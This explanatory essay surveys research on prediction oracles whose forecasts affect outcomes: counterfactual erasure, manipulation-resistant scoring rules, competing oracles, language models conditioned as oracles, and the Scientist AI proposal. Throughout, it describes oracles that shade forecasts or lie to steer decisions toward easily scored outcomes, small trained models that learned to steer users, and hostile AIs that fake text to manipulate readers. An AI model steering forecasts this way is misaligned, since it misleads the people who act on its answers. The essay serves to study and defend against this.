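Holtman describes the erasures in Armstrong and O'Rorke's design as experiments that supply the missing data. He also suggests that the record may contain a substitute in the occasions when people read the answer to an unrelated question, which told them as little about the current one as an erased answer would. If the baker once asked only about an eclipse, her sales that week show what she sells without a sales forecast.

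The version with real erasures needs a draw that the oracle cannot predict, an isolated judge, and people who tolerate missing answers. The oracle can then be a single trained network whose workings nobody understands, though its goal depends on what it learned. Holtman's version answers every question, but its world model must be editable and separate from the planner. Whoever edits the model must also find every route by which the answer reaches people in it. If they blank the screen but forget that the baker's assistant reads the printer, the planner can still gain by influencing the assistant.

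Mistakes in the model are less serious than mistakes in the editing. If the model has the wrong baseline for a company, the forecast will be wrong, but the oracle can't raise its score by changing the imaginary profit as long as the edit blocks every route from the answer to that profit. Neither version solves the problem of a second oracle. If people in the planning model see a blank screen and consult another oracle, the forecast will describe a world that readers find hard to interpret.

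### Scoring answers that people read

The rival approach is designed on the assumption that people will read the forecast and react to it. Machine learning researchers call this subject performative prediction, a term Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020.

Their work distinguishes two goals that are the same when predictions don't affect outcomes. A prediction is performatively optimal if no other prediction would have a better expected score, counting each prediction's effects on the outcome. It is performatively stable if it has the best expected score when the outcome probabilities it produces are held fixed. For probability forecasts under a strictly proper scoring rule (one whose expected value is highest only for an honest report), the stable predictions are exactly the self-confirming ones.

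A small example shows the two goals coming apart. An oracle announces the chance p of a petrol shortage next week, and drivers fill their tanks if the number worries them. Suppose the real chance is

q = 0.225 + 0.25p

The only self-confirming prediction is 30 per cent. The expected squared error of any announcement is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

which is 0.21 at 30 per cent. If the oracle announces 20 per cent, the real chance is 27.5 per cent and the expected error is 0.205. That is the lowest it can get, so an oracle that maximises its score tells drivers the risk is 20 per cent when it is 27.5.

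A small departure from the honest forecast shows why. Lowering the announcement from 30 to 29 per cent creates a gap between p and q of 0.75 points, which adds 0.00006 to the expected error when squared. It also makes a shortage a little less likely and therefore easier to predict, which removes about 0.001, some 18 times as much as the gap adds. Oesterheld and colleagues show that the problem extends beyond squared error. For every strictly proper scoring rule and every self-confirming prediction strictly between 0 and 1, they can construct a world in which that prediction is the only self-confirming one and a different prediction scores better. They can do this even if the world dampens the influence of forecasts, as in the petrol example.

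They also limit how far the best-scoring forecast can stray. Write α for the largest change in the real probability per unit of change in the forecast, which is 0.25 here. With two outcomes and squared error,

|p − q| ≤ α · |p − ½|

If α is below 1, there is a single self-confirming prediction p*, and

|p − p*| ≤ α/(1 − α) · |p − ½|

In the petrol example, the limits are 7.5 and 10 percentage points, and the oracle reaches both. The worst possible error is half of α, so if each point of forecast moves the real chance by at most a fifth of a point, the oracle can mislead people by up to 10 percentage points.

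With more outcomes, the errors are similar in size, though usually well below the limits. Oesterheld and colleagues simulated forecasts over five outcomes in 1,000 randomly generated worlds, and 948 of the simulations finished in time. They measured error as the straight-line distance between the announced and real lists of probabilities. The average error was 0.100, and the median was 0.076.

In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) had already found that proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating a yes-or-no event. In Chan's models, which also include audits, a simple class of scoring rules removes this reward.

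### Almost honest forecasts

For a yes-or-no event, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a suitable scoring rule can make the error as small as anyone likes, provided the designer knows a limit on α. Armstrong's recipe for scoring rules starts from an upward-curving function g. When q changes in a straight line with p, the best-scoring announcement, if it lies strictly between 0 and 1, satisfies

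p − q = α · g′(p) / g″(p)

where g′ is the slope of g and g″ is the rate at which that slope changes. Squared error corresponds to g(p) = p² − p, which makes the ratio p − ½. An exponential function, g(p) = e^(Kp), makes the ratio 1/K everywhere, so the designer can shrink the error by choosing a large K. With K = 25 in the petrol example, the oracle announces 31.3 per cent and the real chance is 30.3.

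The rule that achieves this accuracy penalises a small error about 485 million times as heavily when the real chance is 90 per cent as when it is 10 per cent. A system trained on such scores would have almost no reason to get low probabilities right. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under every rule with this kind of guarantee, the penalty for an error varies enormously, even between moderate probabilities. For three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every world with a given α.

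Near-perfect accuracy does not remove the original worry, because an exponential rule still makes the oracle prefer one self-confirming prediction when there are several. In the bank example, where forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent are self-confirming, a rule based on e^(Kp) favours a forecast near 90, which causes a run, while a rule based on e^(−Kp) favours one near 10. The designer can pick the second rule if failure is obviously the worse outcome, but is then choosing which outcome the oracle helps bring about.

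Another option is to stop rewarding the oracle for its effect on the outcome. Training that treats recorded outcomes as fixed does this, as does a prediction market, where people trade on what they expect to happen. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if each trader has little weight, the market's forecast ends up close to a self-confirming one, because no trader can gain much by moving the price towards an outcome that is easier to predict.

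### Asking what would happen after each action

A forecast usually affects an outcome because somebody acts on it. An oracle could therefore give a separate forecast for each action that person might take. If the forecast affects the outcome only through the action, and no hidden factor affects both the action and the outcome, the correct forecast for each action does not depend on what the oracle announces.

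*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) proves that, when nothing else is known, a correct forecast is guaranteed if and only if the causal diagram meets this condition. It gives a simplified example from the Covid-19 pandemic. Officials order social distancing if the forecast chance of a large outbreak is above 50 per cent. Distancing always prevents an outbreak, and without it an outbreak is certain. No single number can be right, because a forecast above 50 per cent leads officials to prevent the outbreak, while a forecast of 50 per cent or below lets it happen. But the conditional forecast "100 per cent without distancing, 0 per cent with it" is correct whatever the officials do.

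Asking for a separate forecast for each possible action gives an oracle a new way to manipulate the decision. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit with patients who have a 90 per cent chance of dying, or 20 per cent if they get extra care. If the oracle reported both numbers honestly, the unit would give the care, and the oracle's expected squared error would be 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16. If it instead claimed that 95 per cent of patients die even with extra care, the unit would withhold the care. The oracle would then be scored only on its accurate forecast of 90 per cent, with an expected error of 0.09. The false forecast would not be penalised, because nobody would find out what the care would have done.

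Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that this problem has no general solution for a single forecaster. No scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike lets a decision-maker always take the action they would prefer if they knew the truth. Hudson avoids this limit by using more than one forecaster.

### Two oracles in competition

In Hudson's scheme, two or more oracles forecast the result of every action, and each oracle's score is its accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others, so the scores add up to zero. If the unit chooses an action whose result is easy to predict, every oracle's accuracy improves equally, so their scores don't change and no oracle gains by steering the choice.

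The decision-maker also needs a suitable rule for handling disagreement between the oracles. One rule is to take the most favourable forecast for each action, then choose the action whose forecast is best. Suppose one oracle claims that extra care leaves a 95 per cent chance of death and the other honestly says 20 per cent. The unit uses the 20 per cent forecast and gives the extra care. The liar's expected squared error is 0.7225 and its rival's is 0.16, so the liar's score, which is its rival's error minus its own, is −0.5625.

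If both oracles tell the same lie, the unit withholds care and both score 0. Either one could then do better by telling the truth, because the unit would give the care and the honest oracle would score 0.5625 at the other's expense. Exaggerating an action's benefits fails too, because the unit would choose that action and expose the error. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium (where no oracle can improve its score by changing only its own forecasts) the decision-maker takes the best action and gets an honest forecast for it. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike and all forecasters alike, only these zero-sum rules can provide the incentive.

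The guarantee is weaker for actions nobody takes, where an oracle has no incentive to lie but may have no incentive to be accurate either. Hudson shows that a decision-maker can fix this by occasionally choosing at random among reasonable actions, with no chance of choosing a disastrous one. A decision-maker can also handle a long list of actions by repeatedly splitting it in half and comparing the halves, which finds the best of 1,024 actions in ten rounds.

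The proofs assume that every oracle knows the true probabilities and that the listed actions include every reaction that matters. A patient who hears "90 per cent" may lose hope and stop eating, so the forecast can affect the outcome without changing the choice of treatment. The scores add up to zero only while the scoring program is intact. A hostile AI that could reward both oracles for the same harmful message would give them a shared incentive to send it.

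### How the incentive can arise unintentionally

Training on stored outcomes does not reward an oracle for changing them, so one might ask why anybody needs a special scoring rule. Hudson names four ways a system could still come to make predictions for their effects:

- It searches for the prediction with the best expected score, because designers built it to or because it learned to.
- Something other than gradient descent selects it, such as population-based training or competition between companies.
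- It learned only from historical data, and its behaviour carries over in an unexpected way to a setting where its predictions have influence.
- Developers build it by some method that does not adjust it with gradients at all.

In the experiments, Hudson created the incentive directly by using gradient descent to reward a model for its influence on the user's choice. Each simulated user chose among eight actions, which led to eight possible outcomes with probabilities set by a randomly generated neural network. Without protection, the model became more accurate about the chosen action because it learned to steer users towards predictable actions. Its accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the users' results stopped improving. Models trained on zero-sum scores kept getting more accurate, and their users did better.

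Hudson also tried to retrain models that had already learned to manipulate. Making a model compete against an identical copy worked about as well as removing the reward for influence, because the two methods change the model in almost the same way. Hubinger noticed the same thing about his own zero-sum proposal in 2019. Competition between two slightly different forecasts from the same model removed more of the manipulation, and faster. Hudson suspects the small differences help because they let the more accurate forecaster gain when the user picks an action on which the two disagree.

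These are small models in an artificial world, and the experimenter built the incentive into it. They show that zero-sum scores can counteract a known incentive, but not whether the scores would change the aims of a system that had acquired the incentive in one of the four listed ways.

### Scoring without a second oracle

Boeken and colleagues build on work by Hudson and by Oesterheld and colleagues. They extend the impossibility result for a single forecaster to many ways people might respond to forecasts, and propose two workarounds.

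One is to reward the oracle mainly for how well the decision turns out and add a smaller bonus for accuracy. In the hospital example, the oracle could earn 1 if the patient survives, plus half of (1 minus its squared error). An honest forecast leads to extra care and an expected reward of 0.8 + 0.42 = 1.22. If the oracle's forecast persuades the unit not to give that care, its expected reward is at most 0.1 + 0.455 = 0.555. The bonus must be too small to outweigh the difference between a good action and a bad one, so the designer needs to know roughly how large that difference is.

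This oracle is supposed to influence the outcome, and the design can be no better than its definition of a good result. Survival is easy to record, but when the goal is harder to state, Yudkowsky's objection to scoring an adviser by its effect on the patient applies. Hudson adds that the outcome may change what people want or their ability to report it.

The other method removes the part of the squared error that comes from the outcome being hard to predict. If the same forecast applies to n separate cases, and the event happens in a fraction r of them, the penalty for announcing p is

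(r − p)² − r(1 − r)/(n − 1)

On average this equals (q − p)², which removes the unpredictable part. Suppose the oracle announces a 30 per cent chance of a petrol shortage in each of two similar towns, and 30 per cent is right. The penalty is 0.49 if both run short, 0.09 if neither does and −0.21 if only one does. These outcomes have probabilities of 9, 49 and 42 per cent, so the average penalty is 0. Announcing 20 per cent, which was the best answer under ordinary squared error, now has an average penalty of 0.0056.

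The method needs at least two independent outcomes for each forecast, which is reasonable for patients or towns but unworkable for a particular bank, which can fail only once. It also makes every self-confirming prediction equally good. If forecasts of 10 and 90 per cent would both come true, the oracle has no incentive to cause or avoid a run.

### Which approach fits which question

| Approach | Does the oracle gain by changing the outcome? | Is the answer accurate once people act on it? | What it requires |
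|---|---|---|---|
| Real erasures | No | Only if reactions matter little | Withheld answers and an isolated judge |
| Erasure in the planning model (Holtman) | No | Only if reactions matter little | A correct world model that people can edit |
| Exponential scoring (Oesterheld and colleagues) | Yes | Nearly, for yes-or-no events | A known limit on the forecast's influence |
| Competing oracles (Hudson) | No | Yes, for the action taken | A full list of actions and well-informed oracles |
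| Reward for results plus accuracy (Boeken and colleagues) | Yes, towards the stated goal | Yes, for the action taken | A correct statement of the goal |
| Score with unpredictability removed (Boeken and colleagues) | No, but it may pick any self-confirming answer | Yes | Several outcomes for each forecast |

A hospital choosing between two treatments is a good case for competing oracles because the actions are few, the results are easy to record, and doctors need to know what will happen after they act. Public forecasts are harder because nobody can list everything that millions of depositors might do after reading that their bank is in trouble, so an oracle can't give a separate forecast for each action. A scoring rule can then make the published forecast accurate, but the forecast may still cause a bank run. Erasure removes the oracle's reward for starting a run, but depositors may be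 badly misled if they think the forecast describes their own world rather than one in which nobody read it.

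## Language models as oracles, and whether training yields the intended one

The designs so far assume that somebody writes down what the oracle maximises. Nobody does this for a language model, a program trained to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. Developers choose the data and the loss function, and gradient descent finds parameters that give a low loss on that data. Many different oracles could achieve the same loss but may behave very differently once people rely on them.

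### Oracles that fit the same data

Rubi and Johannes classify these oracles by what they would do in situations that never came up in training. They distinguish consequence-aware from consequence-blind oracles and describe several other differences that cannot be detected from historical records.

An episodic oracle makes each forecast as accurate as it can. Another oracle might maximise the total accuracy of all the forecasts it ever makes, and a third might minimise its total error. All three give the same answers on old records, because no forecast there affects which question comes next. In use, the second scores better if people ask many easy questions quickly, and the third scores better if they stop asking. Either might give a worse forecast today to influence what people ask later, or whether they ask at all.

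Oracles can also differ in whether they aim to be accurate when they answer or to be proved right later. Suppose an oracle predicts on Monday that a baker will run out of flour by Friday, and on Wednesday she asks it how much flour to order. An oracle that aims to be proved right would recommend too little, while one that aims only to be accurate when it answers would have no reason to. Historical records are consistent with both kinds of oracle, because an oracle predicting past events has no later chance to influence them.

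A third difference is whether an oracle considers only what its answer causes, or also what the answer indicates about how similar oracles answer. A clever oracle of the second kind would behave like the first throughout training. But even if it cared only about the current episode, it could later give a less accurate answer, expecting its copies to do the same for it.

Two oracles can score alike in training and differ in use. For example, the organisers of a street market want to know the chance that it will go ahead on Saturday, and they have two oracles trained on records of past markets, when nobody published a forecast. One reports the probability it estimates, and the other reports the number with the best expected score. If the market went ahead on 60 per cent of similar Saturdays, both answer 60 per cent, because a proper scoring rule gives the honest estimate the best expected score,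 and so they score the same on every record.

Now suppose the organisers publish the forecast, and stallholders come only if they expect a market. In Rubi and Johannes's example, publishing a forecast of 80 per cent makes the chance of a market 80 per cent, and publishing 30 per cent makes it 30 per cent. The expected squared error is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for the first forecast and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for the second, so the score-maximising oracle prefers 80 per cent. If a forecast of 10 per cent also came true, its expected error would be only 0.09, and the same oracle would prefer it, which would make the market unlikely. The honest oracle has no preference between forecasts that all come true, but it still has to choose one, and nothing in its training determined how.

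Rubi and Johannes see some reason to expect training to produce the honest oracle. Both the honest oracle and the score-maximising one have to estimate the probability, but the score-maximising one does extra work that has no benefit in training. This argument from simplicity is sensible, though gradient descent does not always find the simplest solution.

Even a consequence-blind oracle can give a self-confirming answer if its picture of the world includes a computer that answers questions about street markets and it does not recognise that computer as itself. To predict what will happen on Saturday, it has to predict what the computer will announce, which means predicting what the computer predicts, and so on. This chain can end in a self-confirming answer even though the oracle did not choose it for its effects.

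Rubi and Johannes think training will probably produce an episodic oracle, but they point out that no gradient pushes towards one and that developers had no way to test for it. When a commenter asked why developers shouldn't rely on this default, another replied that it is easy to lose, for example through reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of turning a text predictor into an assistant by rewarding replies that people like.

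### Asking a language model about another world

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al., 2023) examines how people might use a very capable language model as an oracle. It compares the model to a predictor of what a camera will record. The "camera" is the whole process that turns events into training text, including the people who write about the events and the software that collects the pages. To predict the camera's output well, a model needs some picture of the world behind the text. Hubinger and colleagues accept that a language model might instead be a loose collection of rules of thumb, or an agent that only pretends to predict. But they think training is more likely to instil prediction than any other objective they know of, because prediction is so simple.

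People question such a model by conditioning it, which means supplying some text and asking what would follow if that text really existed. The model treats the text as if a camera had recorded it, so the claims in the text may still be false. For example, a headline about a bakery selling 1,000 loaves in a day could appear because there was a festival or because the journalist exaggerated.

Small changes to a prompt can greatly change a language model's output. Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and it generated a reply that no single solution exists. When they added "ARC Technical Report", a reference to a research group, before the title, the model generated the opening of a report presented as a full solution. The longer title made a different kind of document likely, but it did not ensure that the solution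 would work.

Under this proposal, people would ask the model to predict what human researchers would write after years of work on AI safety, which resembles Wei Dai's winning question about future forum posts. Dai's oracle learns to answer such questions from erasures, while a language model finishes training before anyone asks.

### When the likeliest author is a hostile AI

The better the text people ask for, the more likely it is that an AI wrote it. In 1990, the best explanation for an exceptionally strong game of chess was that two excellent people had played it, but by 2022 the best explanation was that a computer had. Hubinger and colleagues saw a similar effect when GPT-3.5 ended an essay on the future of AI with "This article was written by an AI writer." When they put the question of authorship at the top of the essay instead, the model named the author as Sophia. They acknowledge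 that later training may have biased the model towards calling itself an AI.

The danger is that the model predicts text that a hostile AI would write to manipulate its readers. In the bucket chain, a hostile AI had to reward the oracle for passing on its message, whereas here the model passes it on because it is trying to predict accurately. The model doesn't have to be superhuman to be dangerous, since even a person doing their best to write what a hostile superintelligence would write would be a dangerous adviser.

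A short calculation shows how asking for more increases the risk. Write h for the probability, by the model's estimate, that a hostile AI already exists and would fake the text in question, and c for the probability that people would produce this text without one. Once the text appears, the probability that the hostile AI is behind it is

h / (h + (1 − h)c)

Suppose h is one in 1,000. If people would produce the text one time in ten, the result is about 1 per cent. If they would produce it only one time in 100,000, as might be true of a complete solution to a very hard problem by next year, the result is 99 per cent.

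Most of the remedies that Hubinger and colleagues consider try to lower h or raise c:

- **Predict only the near future.** This leaves less time for a new hostile AI to appear, but people are also less likely to solve a hard problem so quickly.
- **Describe a world where AI progress has stopped.** The text might report the destruction of chip factories, or even a nuclear war that enough safety researchers survive. This cannot rule out a hostile AI that already exists and is faking the reports.
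- **Train only on older text.** Hostile AI was less likely then, but the model loses much of its data.
- **Remove all AI-written text from the training data.** A hostile AI could still persuade people to write what it wants.
- **Split the work into many short predictions.** If each has an independent 1 per cent chance of containing a hostile AI's text, the chance that at least one of 100 does is 63 per cent. Feeding one result into the next is worse, because a year of research that appears overnight is even harder to explain innocently.

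Hubinger and colleagues also suggest never asking for more than the model can deliver, since a more ambitious request adds risk without improving the answer. They accept that conditioning stops being safe for work beyond what any human society could produce. They also find it awkward that the approach works best if hostile AI is unlikely, since that is when people need it least.

### Counterfactual questions for a trained model

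Self-confirming predictions are a separate problem for a language model. As with any oracle trained on historical records, nothing in its training data would teach it either to account for its own influence or to ignore it.

Readers provide some protection, because they will not carry out a plan that the model predicts will end badly for them. Rubi and Johannes find this mildly reassuring, since a prediction only has to look good enough for people to go along with it. Hubinger and colleagues worry more that this protection favours futures that merely look good. The protection also fails when each person does best by acting on bad news, as when shareholders sell because they have read that prices will fall.

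A language model can be used like a counterfactual oracle by asking it to predict a world in which nobody reads its answer. Telling it only that people ignored a powerful predictor may backfire, because people would rarely do that, and the model may infer that a hostile AI has taken over. Hubinger and colleagues prefer to have people commit in advance to ignoring the answer whenever a random number generator gives a certain result. The question then includes that result as a premise. In Armstrong's design, the answer is really erased in some cases, and the training score comes from those cases, whereas here the erasure is only part of the question.

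The premise has to be believable. Suppose again that the model assigns a probability of one in 1,000 to a hostile AI already existing, and assigns certainty to such an AI rigging the draw. If the draw normally leads people to ignore one answer in 100, the premise that it has done so raises the probability of a hostile AI to about 9 per cent. If the draw normally leads them to ignore one answer in ten, the probability rises only to about 1 per cent. Making erasures rare lets people use more of the answers they need, but it makes this version of the design more dangerous.

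Other predictors cause a further problem, as with the two newspapers, because people may ignore this model's answer but read another model's prediction of it. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the question should describe a world with no powerful AI, and they are generally pessimistic about relying on ignored answers.

They also consider asking only about the past, which a new forecast cannot change. But the model has information about at least one later event, its own creation. It might therefore predict only histories that lead to that event, and then predict its own output in them.

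### Whether clean training labels are enough

A much simpler proposal is to rely on clean training labels, meaning that nobody reads a training forecast until its outcome is known. On this view, the counterfactual oracle's whole purpose is to get clean labels, and randomly selecting training episodes is just one way to do that. A language model trained on old text would already have clean labels.

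The opposing view is that a very capable model could work out that self-confirming predictions exist even if its training data contained none. In one rather extreme example, an oracle has to complete a piece of text. It considers the possibility that a hostile AI has taken over, studied the oracle's parameters, and filled the solar system with copies of this text, each ending with words that would turn the oracle into that hostile AI. Because these copies would vastly outnumber any others, the oracle predicts their ending, writes it, and becomes the hostile AI. Defenders of clean labels find this far-fetched and think people should worry more about AI agents.

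Clean labels remove the reward for influencing outcomes, but they don't settle how a model should answer when the right answer depends on what it says. If it is asked about the bank for which forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent would each come true, it has to choose one of them, give a forecast that will be wrong, or describe what would happen without its forecast. Still, a model can know about self-confirming predictions without preferring the harmful ones. The two street-market oracles can know the same facts, even though only one has a reason to steer outcomes. The story about the solar system therefore shows at most that clean labels do not guarantee safety, and it depends on the oracle taking a very strange possibility seriously.

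Checking a model's accuracy would not show that it isn't steering outcomes either. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because a public forecast can defeat itself. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), however, proves that it is always possible to efficiently find predictions that shape outcomes and still pass strict tests of calibration, which check, for example, that events called 70 per cent likely happen 70 per cent of the time.

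### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, and colleagues proposed an AI that makes predictions without having goals. They argue that an agent needs intelligence, goals and some means of acting on the world to be dangerous. Their "Scientist AI" is meant to be intelligent but to have no goals and very limited means of acting. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues set out a formal case for its safety. Several of them work at LawZero, the research organisation Bengio founded.

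The central part is a predictor that reads a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. If it answers to the nearest per cent, each answer is one of 101 values and carries less than 7 bits, so in form it is a low-bandwidth oracle. But the full system can also show the reasoning behind a probability, which gives it far more room to influence a reader.

Training starts by rewriting the data. Direct measurements, program outputs and proofs count as facts, while almost everything else becomes a record that somebody said it. For example, a record might state that the Flat Earth Society claimed in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The record is true even though the claim is false. When people ask about the claim itself, the predictor must judge it on all the evidence instead of continuing the text as a believer would. This also partly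 protects against hostile text, because a manipulative essay enters the data only as evidence that something wrote it. Bengio and colleagues accept that an attacker who corrupted much of the data, or the rewriting program, might still succeed.

The predictor's target is the Bayesian posterior, the set of probabilities that follows from initial assumptions and a fixed body of data. Training must also be consequence-invariant, meaning that developers may not reward, rank or select a predictor according to what happens when people use its answers. This rules out running 20 bakery oracles in 20 towns and keeping the one that did best. Developers may add later events to the data for a new predictor, but only as ordinary records.

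*AI Safety* (2026) describes supervising other systems as a likely use for such a predictor. For instance, an AI agent might propose installing a software patch, and the predictor would estimate the consequences before anyone allowed the installation.

### How an honest forecast could still steer

Bengio and colleagues use an example to show why accuracy isn't enough and what their condition adds. A marker starts at 0 on a number line and moves one step left or right at a time. An oracle announces the chance that the next step will be to the right, and announcing any forecast between 25 and 75 per cent makes it accurate.

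An oracle with the goal of moving the marker to 5 could announce 75 per cent whenever the marker was to the left of 5 and 25 per cent whenever it was to the right. The marker would reach 5 after ten steps on average, and every forecast along the way would be correct.

A predictor would have to lean right at both −3 and 3 to bring the marker to 5 from every side. The formal version of consequence-invariance rules this out by symmetry. Left and right are interchangeable at the start, so a predictor that treats them alike and leans right at −3 must lean left by the same amount at 3. Bengio and colleagues prove that the exact posterior has this kind of symmetry for any futures that its initial assumptions treat as interchangeable.

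They acknowledge that the protection has gaps. A predictor could still steer the marker to 0, since 0 is its own mirror image. A bank run and a quiet month also differ in so many ways that it is far from clear any symmetry connects them. The condition applies to the training process, but a partly trained predictor can still make lopsided errors. They say it would be hard to check from a system's behaviour whether its training met the condition.

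### Who chooses among self-confirming answers

In this design, people, or the ordinary program around the predictor, ask it what would happen if each possible forecast were published. For the bank, the chance of a run would be 15.8 per cent after a published forecast of 20 per cent, and 10 per cent after a forecast of 10 per cent. Each question has one right answer, so the predictor never has to choose between self-confirming forecasts. The conditional forecasts of Boeken and colleagues work for a similar reason, since the question specifies how people will react.

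The surrounding program finds that forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 would each come true if published. It then picks one using a rule that people have written and checked, such as choosing the forecast with the lowest predicted harm. Rubi and Johannes had hoped to avoid choosing between outcomes, because deciding which outcome is better for people is the problem that makes agents hard to build safely. Bengio and colleagues keep the choice but put it in a rule that people can inspect.

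If no forecast would come true, the program publishes the one that comes closest, which may still be far off. In the pandemic example, officials prevent the outbreak if the forecast is above 50 per cent, and otherwise the outbreak is certain. The closest forecast is therefore 50 per cent, which is wrong by 50 percentage points.

The program also contains a guardrail, which withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by too much. Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the chance that the harm happens and the chance that it doesn't. Doubling the risk from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000 adds about 0.69. Small increases can add up, so 50 answers that each added 0.1 would raise a risk of one in 1,000 to about 13 per cent. Bengio and colleagues therefore have to assume separately that the guardrail keeps the total risk acceptable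 when the predictor is perfectly honest.

### What Bengio and colleagues prove

Their main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that raises the risk of a specified harm beyond a set limit even behind the guardrail. They sort all possible predictors into narrow bands by loss. Write R for the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and C for the largest factor by which training can increase that share within a band. At every step of training,

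P(dangerous) ≤ C · R

The proof is short. Within each band, the share of dangerous predictors after training is at most C · R, so the average over all bands is too. If R is one in a trillion and C is a million, the chance of a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. If C is a trillion, the bound rises to 1 and the theorem gives no protection.

Nobody can calculate either number in practice, so the case depends on the arguments that both are small. To argue that R is small, Bengio and colleagues imagine a predictor that guards a mental-health chatbot. For the chatbot to seriously harm 100 healthy users, the predictor might have to misjudge 100 replies to each of them. If each error independently had a 1 per cent chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

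They call this number illustrative, and the theorem does not assume independence. But the errors of a single neural network often share a cause. If one predictor in 1,000 tended to underestimate slow psychological harm by enough to let the chatbot through, R would be at least one in 1,000, however many replies the harm required. The argument is also weaker for harm that needs only one bad answer, such as a message that persuades someone to open the box.

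The argument for a small C is that training contains no signal about consequences, so nothing steers it toward the dangerous predictors. Bengio and colleagues consider the objection that a hidden goal might form inside the predictor. They reply that acting on it would require many coordinated errors, and that such patterns of error are rare at every level of loss. This again relies on R being small. They also concede that a predictor might hold information it cannot express in words, so questioning it would not reveal that information.

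A simpler result does not depend on C. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the honest posterior, so if the posterior behind its guardrail is safe, the predictor is also safe in the limit. But the predictors people use will still be some way from that limit.

The paper covers a single predictor and leaves interactions among several for later work, so it does not address Armstrong's worry about deals between oracles. It also lists requirements for rewriting the data but does not give a finished method. Developers could test parts of the paper's argument, for example by searching for dangerous predictors among those with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous predictors are rare, but finding none would not prove it.

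### Testing language models for the incentive

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to test directly whether a language model chooses forecasts for their effect on the outcome. The closest evidence comes from systems that influenced people for other reasons. The AIs in the British experiments were instructed to persuade, and the small models that misled users learned to because doing so won approval. Hudson trained small networks that steered users towards predictable choices, but the training directly rewarded this.

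*Latent Coherence* (2026) tests a related property, whether leading language models give mutually consistent probabilities. If a model gives rain a 50 per cent chance, and gives the baker a 40 per cent chance of selling more than 150 loaves if it rains and 80 per cent if it doesn't, it should put her overall chance at 60 per cent. In the experiment, the model has to infer the hidden factor, here the weather, from evidence. Scientist AI's training penalises such inconsistencies, and *Latent Coherence* tests whether ordinary models avoid them without it. Passing would not show that a model lacks the goal of steering outcomes, because the oracle that led the marker to 5 could also pass.

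Researchers could use the street market for a more direct test. They would tell the model that stallholders react to published forecasts in a way that makes both 80 and 30 per cent come true, and ask it for a forecast to publish. They would then ask for the chance of cancellation, for which the self-confirming answers are 20 and 70 per cent. A model that favours predictable outcomes would answer 80 and then 20. A model that favours markets going ahead would give the same two answers, so the researchers would also need cases where the more predictable outcome is the worse one, such as a bank for which forecasts of 10 and 99 per cent both come true. Even then, a model might choose the quiet month because it was trained to sound helpful, and behave differently when a forecast had real readers.
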